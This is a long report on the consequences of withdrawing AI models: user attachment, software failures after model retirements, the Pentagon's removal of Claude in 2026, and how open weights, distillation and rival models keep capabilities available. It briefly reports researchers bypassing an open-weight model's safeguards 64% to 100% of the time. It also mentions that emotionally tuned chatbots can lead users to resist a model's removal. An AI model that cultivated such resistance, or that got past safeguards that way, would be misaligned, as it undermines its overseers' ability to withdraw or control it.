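Users' attachment to a model can itself be a safety reason to withdraw it. OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The users it had most reason to worry about were probably among those most determined to keep the old model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which describes users calling GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This can happen without the model intending it, because a company that trains a chatbot to be warm and agreeable will acquire users who want to keep it, and their protests make it harder to withdraw.

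### Assistants and agents

In all of these studies, someone could still do the work after the tool was gone. Italian programmers could write code without ChatGPT, and the Korean student could send her professor an email with mistakes in it. When people depend on a tool in this way, losing it for days or weeks mostly makes their work slower, rougher or later. It also causes real distress for people who had treated a model as a friend.

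Losing an AI agent that does a whole job can stop the work rather than just slow it down. Suppose a shop uses one to handle its refund requests, from reading the customer's message to sending the money. If the provider switches the model off on a Friday night, requests pile up until an employee notices. She may never have approved a refund, and she may not know which ones the agent left half finished. The shop will lose less if it kept someone who knows the job and a usable record of what the agent was doing.

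The studies of individual users measured neither of these things. The problem could grow if more people, like the undergraduate who had never finished a coding assignment without ChatGPT, enter a job without ever learning to do it unaided. But she is one student, and four days without a chatbot can't show what happens to a company's skills after it has left the work to agents for several years.

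## What breaks in software when its AI model is switched off

When a program's AI model is switched off, the program keeps sending it the same requests, and any feature that needs the answers stays broken until someone changes the program or a fallback takes over. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from planned retirements, which are probably easier to handle than sudden cutoffs.

### How a program asks for its model

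An application that uses a hosted model sends the provider a request containing the user's text, some settings and the model's name, such as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022". The name identifies one fixed version, and its last eight digits are that version's date. A developer typically types the name into the source code once and has no reason to look at it again. When the provider retires that version, requests that worked the day before fail.

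When software sends a request to a model that has been switched off, Anthropic's API returns a 404 error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic leaves developers to choose a new model, as it did when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. Microsoft lets customers on its standard cloud plans choose in advance whether their software switches to a newer version automatically or stops working when the model is retired.

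Other providers keep the old name working and put a different model behind it. In *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, xAI told developers they did not need to change their code, because most requests for the retired models would go to Grok 4.3. The redirect also set how much reasoning the new model did before answering, and xAI charged Grok 4.3's price. Some names never point to one fixed model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A program that uses a name like this won't fail on a retirement date, but its behaviour can change at any time.

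Retiring a model can also break things for people who don't write code. Make, which lets customers build automated workflows from ready-made blocks, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two older Claude models would fail after that date. Each customer had to open the affected workflows and pick another model.

### Failures nobody notices

Programmers often write code that catches errors so that one failed request doesn't crash the whole application, but this can hide the errors that would show that the model is gone. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of open-source applications, describes programs that turned the error into an apologetic chat message, an empty result or a switch to demonstration mode. One application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. One developer found that an analysis feature had been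 failing for weeks after Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

Silent failures of this kind accounted for 14 (about 8%) of the 180 cases in which human readers confirmed that a developer had moved away from a retired model. The true proportion may be higher, since these failures were counted only if someone had noticed and fixed them.

### Four in five developers moved late

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) whose descriptions named a retired model or service along with a word such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "shutdown". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories between 2024 and 2026. Kim then kept those that seemed to move away from a particular model and matched them to official dates from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

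Matching text in this way produces many errors, so two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. The others included updates to lists of models and moves from an older model to the one being shut down. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, which made developers appear to migrate earlier than they did. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by its share of genuine migrations.

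To see how the correction works, suppose 28 matched commits came before a shutdown and 72 after it, and half of the early ones and four fifths of the late ones were genuine migrations. That leaves 14 early migrations and about 58 late ones, so the share that came after the shutdown rises from 72% to about 80%. In the real data, the correction raised this share from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

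Across the matched commits, the median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late changes, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Experience did not seem to help much either. Among the 85 repositories that went through at least two retirements, the late share was 73% both the first time and afterwards, although fixes for the later retirements came sooner.

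A late migration does not always mean that the software broke. The readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Together with the 82% figure, this suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs made after the shutdown. Some of the other developers who migrated late may have had software that still worked. For example, Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it in April 2026.

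The search terms probably also raise the late share, because they would miss a developer who moved to a better model months earlier and described the change as "use Sonnet 4". The data also leave out applications that broke and were never fixed, and counting them would make the record look worse. Kim could see only public repositories. A bank's private code might do better because the bank pays someone to watch for retirement dates, but nobody has measured that.

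### What longer notice does

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. In Kim's data, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. The lowest share of late migrations, about 13%, was for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building assistants that the company closed after a year's notice.

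Kim estimated the link between notice and lateness with a logistic regression, which works in odds. A late share of 89% means about 8.1 late migrations for every early one (0.89 divided by 0.11). In the reweighted version, the coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period is −1.36. Tripling the notice from 60 to 180 days adds about 1.10 to that logarithm, which multiplies the odds by e^(−1.36 × 1.10), or about 0.22. The odds fall from 8.1 to about 1.8, so by this estimate about 64% of these developers would still migrate late.

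This is an association, and it may overstate the effect of notice. Anthropic's notices were all fairly short and OpenAI's were mostly long, so any other difference between the two companies' customers could look like an effect of notice. The late share also varied widely between retirements with nearly the same notice. OpenAI gave about six months' notice for two preview versions of GPT-4, and the late share was 59% for one and 97% for the other.

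The late share for the Assistants API may be low partly because developers had to rewrite code to leave it and so planned ahead. The figure is also incomplete, because OpenAI closed the API on 26 August 2026, only about a month before Kim's data end, and many late fixes had not happened yet. If they arrive at the usual pace, the late share will eventually exceed a third. That would still be far below the 84% already reached for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired three weeks earlier on 61 days' notice.

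The estimate can't be extended to a cutoff without notice, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the shortest notice among the retirements Kim reports individually was 60 days. With no notice, everyone still using the model is late by definition, so what matters is how long repairs take. In Kim's data, developers made 25 times as many fixes in the week after each of three short-notice Claude retirements as in a typical week beforehand. An emergency cutoff that made the news might bring a faster response, because people would know why their software had failed.

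Models withdrawn for safety reasons are likely to be switched off with the least warning. OpenAI's promised notice periods apply unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Microsoft reserves a similar right to retire a model in an emergency.

Providers could make their notices of planned retirements harder to miss. They usually send them by email, which may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. Several developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement from the 404 error. Heroku (2026), a cloud hosting service, adds a warning to each response from a model it is about to retire. OpenAI publishes machine-readable shutdown dates, so a program could check the date every day and alert its owner.

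Planned retirements also come late in a model's commercial life. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models. By the time a developer announced a retirement, the typical version's share of revenue had fallen to about a fortieth of its peak. An emergency order could remove a model at its peak. The difference is smaller in absolute revenue, because the market was growing so quickly that a typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than before.

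### Why some systems cost more to move

About 94% of the migrations in Kim's study changed source code, because the developer had written the model's name there rather than in a separate settings file. Most changes were small, though their size depended on the type of application.

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
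| Agent that uses tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents before answering | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning means training a provider's base model further on a customer's own examples. The result works only with that base model, so when the provider retires it, the customer has to train and test a new one. This may be impossible if the provider has also stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI will stop accepting new ones from existing self-serve customers on 6 January 2027 and will retire GPT-4.1, along with its fine-tuned versions, eight days later. A company that relies on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 has to submit its last training job for a replacement before 6 January or find another provider. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until October 2027.

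Agents probably take more work to move to a new model because the program has to process the model's requests as well as its answers. A refund agent might send the program a request to look up an order, read the result and then send another request to pay the refund. If the new model words one of those requests differently or makes them in another order, the developer has to repair each step that relied on the old behaviour.

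Kim's sorting method exaggerates these differences, though it is unclear by how much. Kim inferred an application's type from the code the developer changed, so an agent whose developer edited only the model's name would count as an application that only sends prompts. A long change is also more likely to include some agent code. But counting lines leaves out testing and approval, such as recertifying a military system.

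Some developers route requests through a layer of software that lets them swap models by editing one entry, but only 3% of migrations were in code that already had one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but the medians only partly support this. Developers with an existing layer added a median of 20 lines, compared with 164 for those who built one during the migration. Those who neither had nor built a layer added just 8, presumably because their applications were simpler.

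Fixes were late about as often with the layer (70%) as without it (72%). This makes sense because the layer makes it easier to change models but doesn't alert developers when a change is due. Automatic fallback to a second model would avoid the wait if the developer had already chosen and tested that model.

Among migrations that named a destination, 8% went to a different provider and 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave their provider than the others. An order covering all of one company's models would prevent developers from switching to another model from the same company, which is what most of them did.

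### When the replacement answers differently

Changing the model name may get an application running again without restoring its behaviour. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company compared eleven candidates that had already passed its checks for things like bias, privacy and cost. Two OpenAI models could not reliably produce the format that Verint's software needed, however good their answers were. A third had the same trouble until the engineers added examples to its instructions.

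Verint's staff then graded a sample of answers by hand to estimate how far they could trust an automatic marker. They also checked response times, writing style and whether each model was available in the regions where customers' data had to stay. They chose Qwen3-32B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, for most of the work, expecting equal or better answers at a lower price. The original instructions worked surprisingly well with other models. Casey and colleagues say that Verint has had to repeat this process about once a year. Few of the developers on GitHub seem to test so carefully, since only 4.5% of the matched commits mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

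An average score can hide a fault that matters to a particular user. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on difficult mathematics but was reliably worse on 6 of the 100 problems.

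The next move, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points when the marker required exact formatting, but barely changed it when the marker ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might not notice a difference, but software that expects an exact format could fail.

Differences between a model and its replacement may be more serious for decisions about people. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) compares two models' decisions to approve or decline the same 50 cases. The second model, which the hosting company had recommended as a replacement for the first, reversed 19 decisions, 18 of them from approve to decline. Chance explains little of this, because repeating the same question to one model rarely changed the decision. But Ku and Siddiqui made the comparison after the tests were over, and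 the two models had run with different settings, which may account for some of the reversals.

### Research and reviews that nobody can repeat

A replacement model, even a better one, can be useless to researchers who need to repeat an experiment on the original. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% used at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, all of those models had been shut down. Only 14% of model mentions gave the exact version, so readers often can't tell which model produced a result.

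Medical research has a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of specific models in article abstracts. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model before publication or was due to do so within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were published after it was retired.

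Saving a model's outputs helps if the model is later withdrawn. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight models could identify the structure of a set of written instructions. Within ten weeks the hosting company had withdrawn four of the models, and nobody could run the study again as designed. Because Sarkar had kept 293 of the models' raw outputs, others could still check much of the analysis. The models were open, so another researcher might be able to run copies elsewhere, but couldn't be sure they behaved like the versions the company had served.

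Once a model is switched off, investigators can't use its saved records to test how it would have decided a different case. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and the system's logs for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule requires the model to remain available. Someone investigating a refusal years later could read what the model decided, but could not test whether it would have approved the same person at a different address.

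Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Until then, only Anthropic and people it gives access to can repeat a test on a preserved model. This matters most when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons, because outsiders may want to check whether it was as dangerous as its provider or the government said, and whether its replacement has the same fault.

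## How the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems

The US Defense Department ordered the removal of Claude from its systems on 27 February 2026. The order allowed six months, but the department took about seven to stop using Claude. Military staff kept using it in the meantime, including in the war with Iran. By comparison, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 less than five hours after it received the export-control order of June 2026.

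The order followed a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The department gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off on military networks the way it switched off Fable 5. Once it had supplied a model to the department or a contractor, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also could not see what military users typed. Only the department and its contractors could have removed Claude, even if Anthropic had found a dangerous fault and wanted the model withdrawn.

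### A deadline that moved twice

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk.

Reports differ on whether the formal designation dates from 3 or 5 March. Hegseth made the decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter, dated the same day, on 4 March. The Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March (Fortune, 2026), and some news reports date the designation from that announcement.

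Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's post, and Treasury staff lost access to Anthropic's models within about a week. An agency can block a chatbot quickly if its staff can do their jobs without it.

Some defence contractors also acted within days. Hegseth's post had barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which went well beyond the law. The department later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts, but by then some companies had already dropped Claude. One investor said most of his companies had large defence contracts and so were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements", according to Capital Brief. This was a familiar kind of overcompliance, since a contractor could replace Claude more easily than it could replace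 its biggest customer.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal in a memo dated 6 March. She gave everyone 180 days and told them to start with systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative. Contractors had to certify by the same deadline that they had complied.

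Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", most likely because a federal judge in California had blocked the designation a week earlier. The judge had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers in the ordinary way, so an order that did not mention the risk was easier to defend.

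The order took months to reach some of the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July, with more than half of the 180 days gone, its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Some of those contractors had heard about the order earlier.

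### What had to be replaced

Installing a different model was the easy part; a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, called it "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But the Pentagon first needed another model it could use on those networks. Claude had been the first AI model approved for them and, until the dispute, the only large language model publicly known to be running on them.

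Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply those networks. But in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving the Iran operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

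The prompts and automated workflows built around Claude were harder to replace. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Reuters reported in Air Force Times that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to put in another model and rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

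Commercial developers face similar work when a provider retires a model, but most can switch without waiting for a security certificate. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on those networks "takes months and months and months".

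Staff also had to change their habits. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss those of its replacement. She said Claude had no connection to weapons and worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software. Its errors could still matter a great deal, because analysts were using it to summarise intelligence during a war. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was using AI to help process roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with a person still involved in the decisions.

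Contractors had to find Claude before they could replace it. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. The appeals court in Washington later accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow, expensive inquiry into every use of Claude by the main contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The clean break still required much of that inquiry, because a company has to look for Claude in its systems to certify that it has removed it.

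Companies were also unsure what counted as an Anthropic product. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Programs that Claude wrote on a network keep running after the network blocks new requests to Claude. Trade associations complained to the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work that Claude had helped to produce.

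### Staff who waited for a settlement

By 19 March, some Pentagon staff had gone back to using Excel to do manually what they had been giving to Claude, such as searching large datasets. One official, who thought the change wasteful, told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". An IT contractor said technical staff hated the change because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

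Others delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ended. Contractors had to choose between committing to a rival model and removing Claude in a way they could easily reverse.

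In March, it was reasonable to expect a settlement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's decision, the Pentagon's own negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Anthropic's chief executive draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials held friendly talks with Anthropic about its new Mythos model. While staff had orders to remove Claude, news reports cited by the district court indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos.

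The courts also gave them conflicting rulings. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which different courts review. The California judge blocked one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August, the day the original six months would have ended. The Washington appeals court refused to suspend the other on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September, four days before the final deadline. In November, Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

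These rulings gave staff less reason to wait than it might seem, because a victory for Anthropic would not have required the Pentagon to use Claude, as the March injunction stated explicitly. A unit that kept its Claude workflows intact could have continued using them only if Hegseth had changed his mind, which he did not do.

### When the removal ended

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the department had completed about 90% of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems and would finish by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products.

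Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the change as nearly finished. Outsiders can't check his 90% figure without a public inventory of where Claude was running, and they can't tell whether it refers to systems, users or requests.

According to the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC put the end of the removal about two months behind the original plan and attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The dates suggest a shorter delay, since early October is about five weeks after 27 August and only days after the official deadline of 29 September.

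That was much faster than Saunders's estimate implied. If every replacement had needed 12 to 18 months of certification from March 2026, the Pentagon would have finished between March and September 2027. His estimate was for replacing whole systems, but the Pentagon may often have kept the system and changed only the model inside it. Officials may also have hurried the approvals, since the defence secretary had set the deadline himself.

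Removing Claude was also easier than replacing everything it did. A team that went back to Excel complied with the order the day it stopped using Claude, even if it never got another model. The completion date therefore marks when the Pentagon stopped depending on Anthropic, but some teams may have taken longer to regain their earlier speed.

### Whether the change went well

Michael said in September that the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. In March, the IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed in those six months, so both could have been right when they spoke. Michael's comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to install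 newer versions of a model it was removing.

One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was much less happy with the government's tools. Using Claude at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This gap is weak evidence that the ban did much harm, because the official attributed it to restrictions within GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect the models to their email. Anthropic and the Pentagon had only been discussing whether to put Claude on that platform when the dispute began, and the same restrictions would have made Claude less useful there too.

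The financial cost is also uncertain. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" without giving a figure. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the government's measures stood in full. After the appeals ruling, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the claimed loss must come from contractors and other customers who stayed away.

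Michael thought the Pentagon's real mistake was relying on a single model. He said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because another company could have overtaken Anthropic at any time. In March he had recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how much they depended on the company (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). By September the department had several suppliers, so it could probably drop one faster than it dropped Claude, but it would still have to rebuild any workflow that staff had tested with only one model.

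## Why a withdrawn capability often stays available

The Pentagon removed Claude but kept using AI, because OpenAI and xAI could supply models that did much of the same work. People who want a model for harmful purposes have similar options when a provider withdraws one. They may already have a copy of a comparable model, or they can switch to a rival's. A government or large company can also try to build its own. In 2026, a hosted model comparable to the leading one became available from another company in about a month, and one that anyone could download became available in roughly four to seven months.

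### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

As copies of a model spread, people adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Alibaba took down the originals, the derivatives would keep working.

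In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

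In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) took the chairs to mean that removing the models would also take several years and cost billions. In their foreword, however, the chairs base that estimate on the earlier hardware. They write that AI models are much harder to trace than equipment, but replacing them can take "months of work".

The companies' own evidence supports the shorter estimate. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It expected replacing one model embedded in a larger system to take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

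Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had contracted with or paid a Chinese developer, so an investigator could not find either company through invoices or a customer list. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. The chairs want an "AI bill of materials", which would tell buyers which models a product contains.

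These estimates describe companies that would obey an order to stop. Clearing an open-weight model out of those companies might take months, but nobody has a way to remove it from everyone else. The committees also found a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet. No American order could remove those models, and their developers could not switch them off remotely.

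### Training on another model's answers

A developer without access to a hosted model's weights can still reproduce some of its abilities through distillation. For example, a company that wants its model to write better code can send a stronger model tens of thousands of programming problems, save the answers and discard any code that fails a test. It then trains its own model to give the remaining answers to the same problems. With enough varied examples, the company's model also gets better at problems that were not in the set.

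Withdrawing the stronger model stops the company from collecting more answers, but the company can still train on the ones it has saved.

In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, MeriTalk reported. The House chairs write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. The evidence about particular models is weaker. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but this remains unproven. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

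People also disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer consistently holds, and cites GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. But a company accused of distillation could have made its model strong through its own research, so GLM-5.1's performance does not settle how much ability distillation transfers.

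Even if Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2, it could have taken little or nothing from Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and four days after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off. That left almost no time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. Fable 5's safeguards also blocked most requests for help with hacking, so anyone distilling it would mainly have collected ordinary code.

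That may still have been useful to someone who wanted a hacking model. KrASIA reports that Z.ai described its next model, GLM-5.3, as "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". If that description is accurate, a model that learns to write software well also learns something about attacking it, and a filter that blocks only hacking answers can't fully prevent this.

### Rivals that caught up

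Anthropic said that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, reproduced the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its own model, Fable 5, back. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so the US government could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 by writing to an American company. If the result is right, people could still get the behaviour from other models after Fable 5 was suspended.

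Mythos 5 was different because, without safeguards, its underlying model could do far more than find the flaws in Amazon's report. OpenAI was the first to offer something comparable. During the suspension, it made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A week later, Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 above every other model for security work. Benchmarks cover only certain tasks, so GPT-5.5-Cyber could lead on those benchmarks and still be worse overall.

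By 12 July, 33 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but on 18 July it announced that the model would stay in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, Anthropic thought many customers would accept OpenAI's model as a substitute.

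The Chinese models were further behind, though the gap varied by task. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI ability, compared with 60 for Fable 5. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models on some security tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated it less favorably in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), as about equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and to Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on hacking.

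A model can top a coding ranking and still be a poor substitute for the hacking capability that worried the government. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for frontend coding, the work of building the parts of a website that users see (The Wire China, 2026). It was much weaker than the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The best American models turned an average of 20 into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 managed none.

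GLM-5.3 was a much closer substitute. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). The extra work seems to have achieved little. Anthropic researchers found that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells stricter safeguards, so it has an interest in these findings, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

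### How many users switched

There is little public data on how many customers left Anthropic during the suspension. On 12 July, an OpenAI employee announced 6 million active users in a post about Codex and ChatGPT Work. The figure is the vendor's own and doesn't show how many of those users came from Anthropic. Willison thought OpenAI was gaining users because of uncertainty over access to Fable 5. By then, though, the government had lifted its controls, and the uncertainty he described was about Anthropic's subscription terms.

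Better data exist for an earlier episode that involved no cutoff. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, visits to Chinese models' websites rose 460% in two months, according to RAND (2026). American models still received about 93% of all visits that August. People evidently try a new model quickly when it is good and cheap, but most keep using the old ones.

Companies that switched models recently seem to have done so more because of price than for fear of another cutoff. DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said in July that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026). Counts of website visits would leave out much of this switching, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't need to visit the developer's site.

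### Building a substitute

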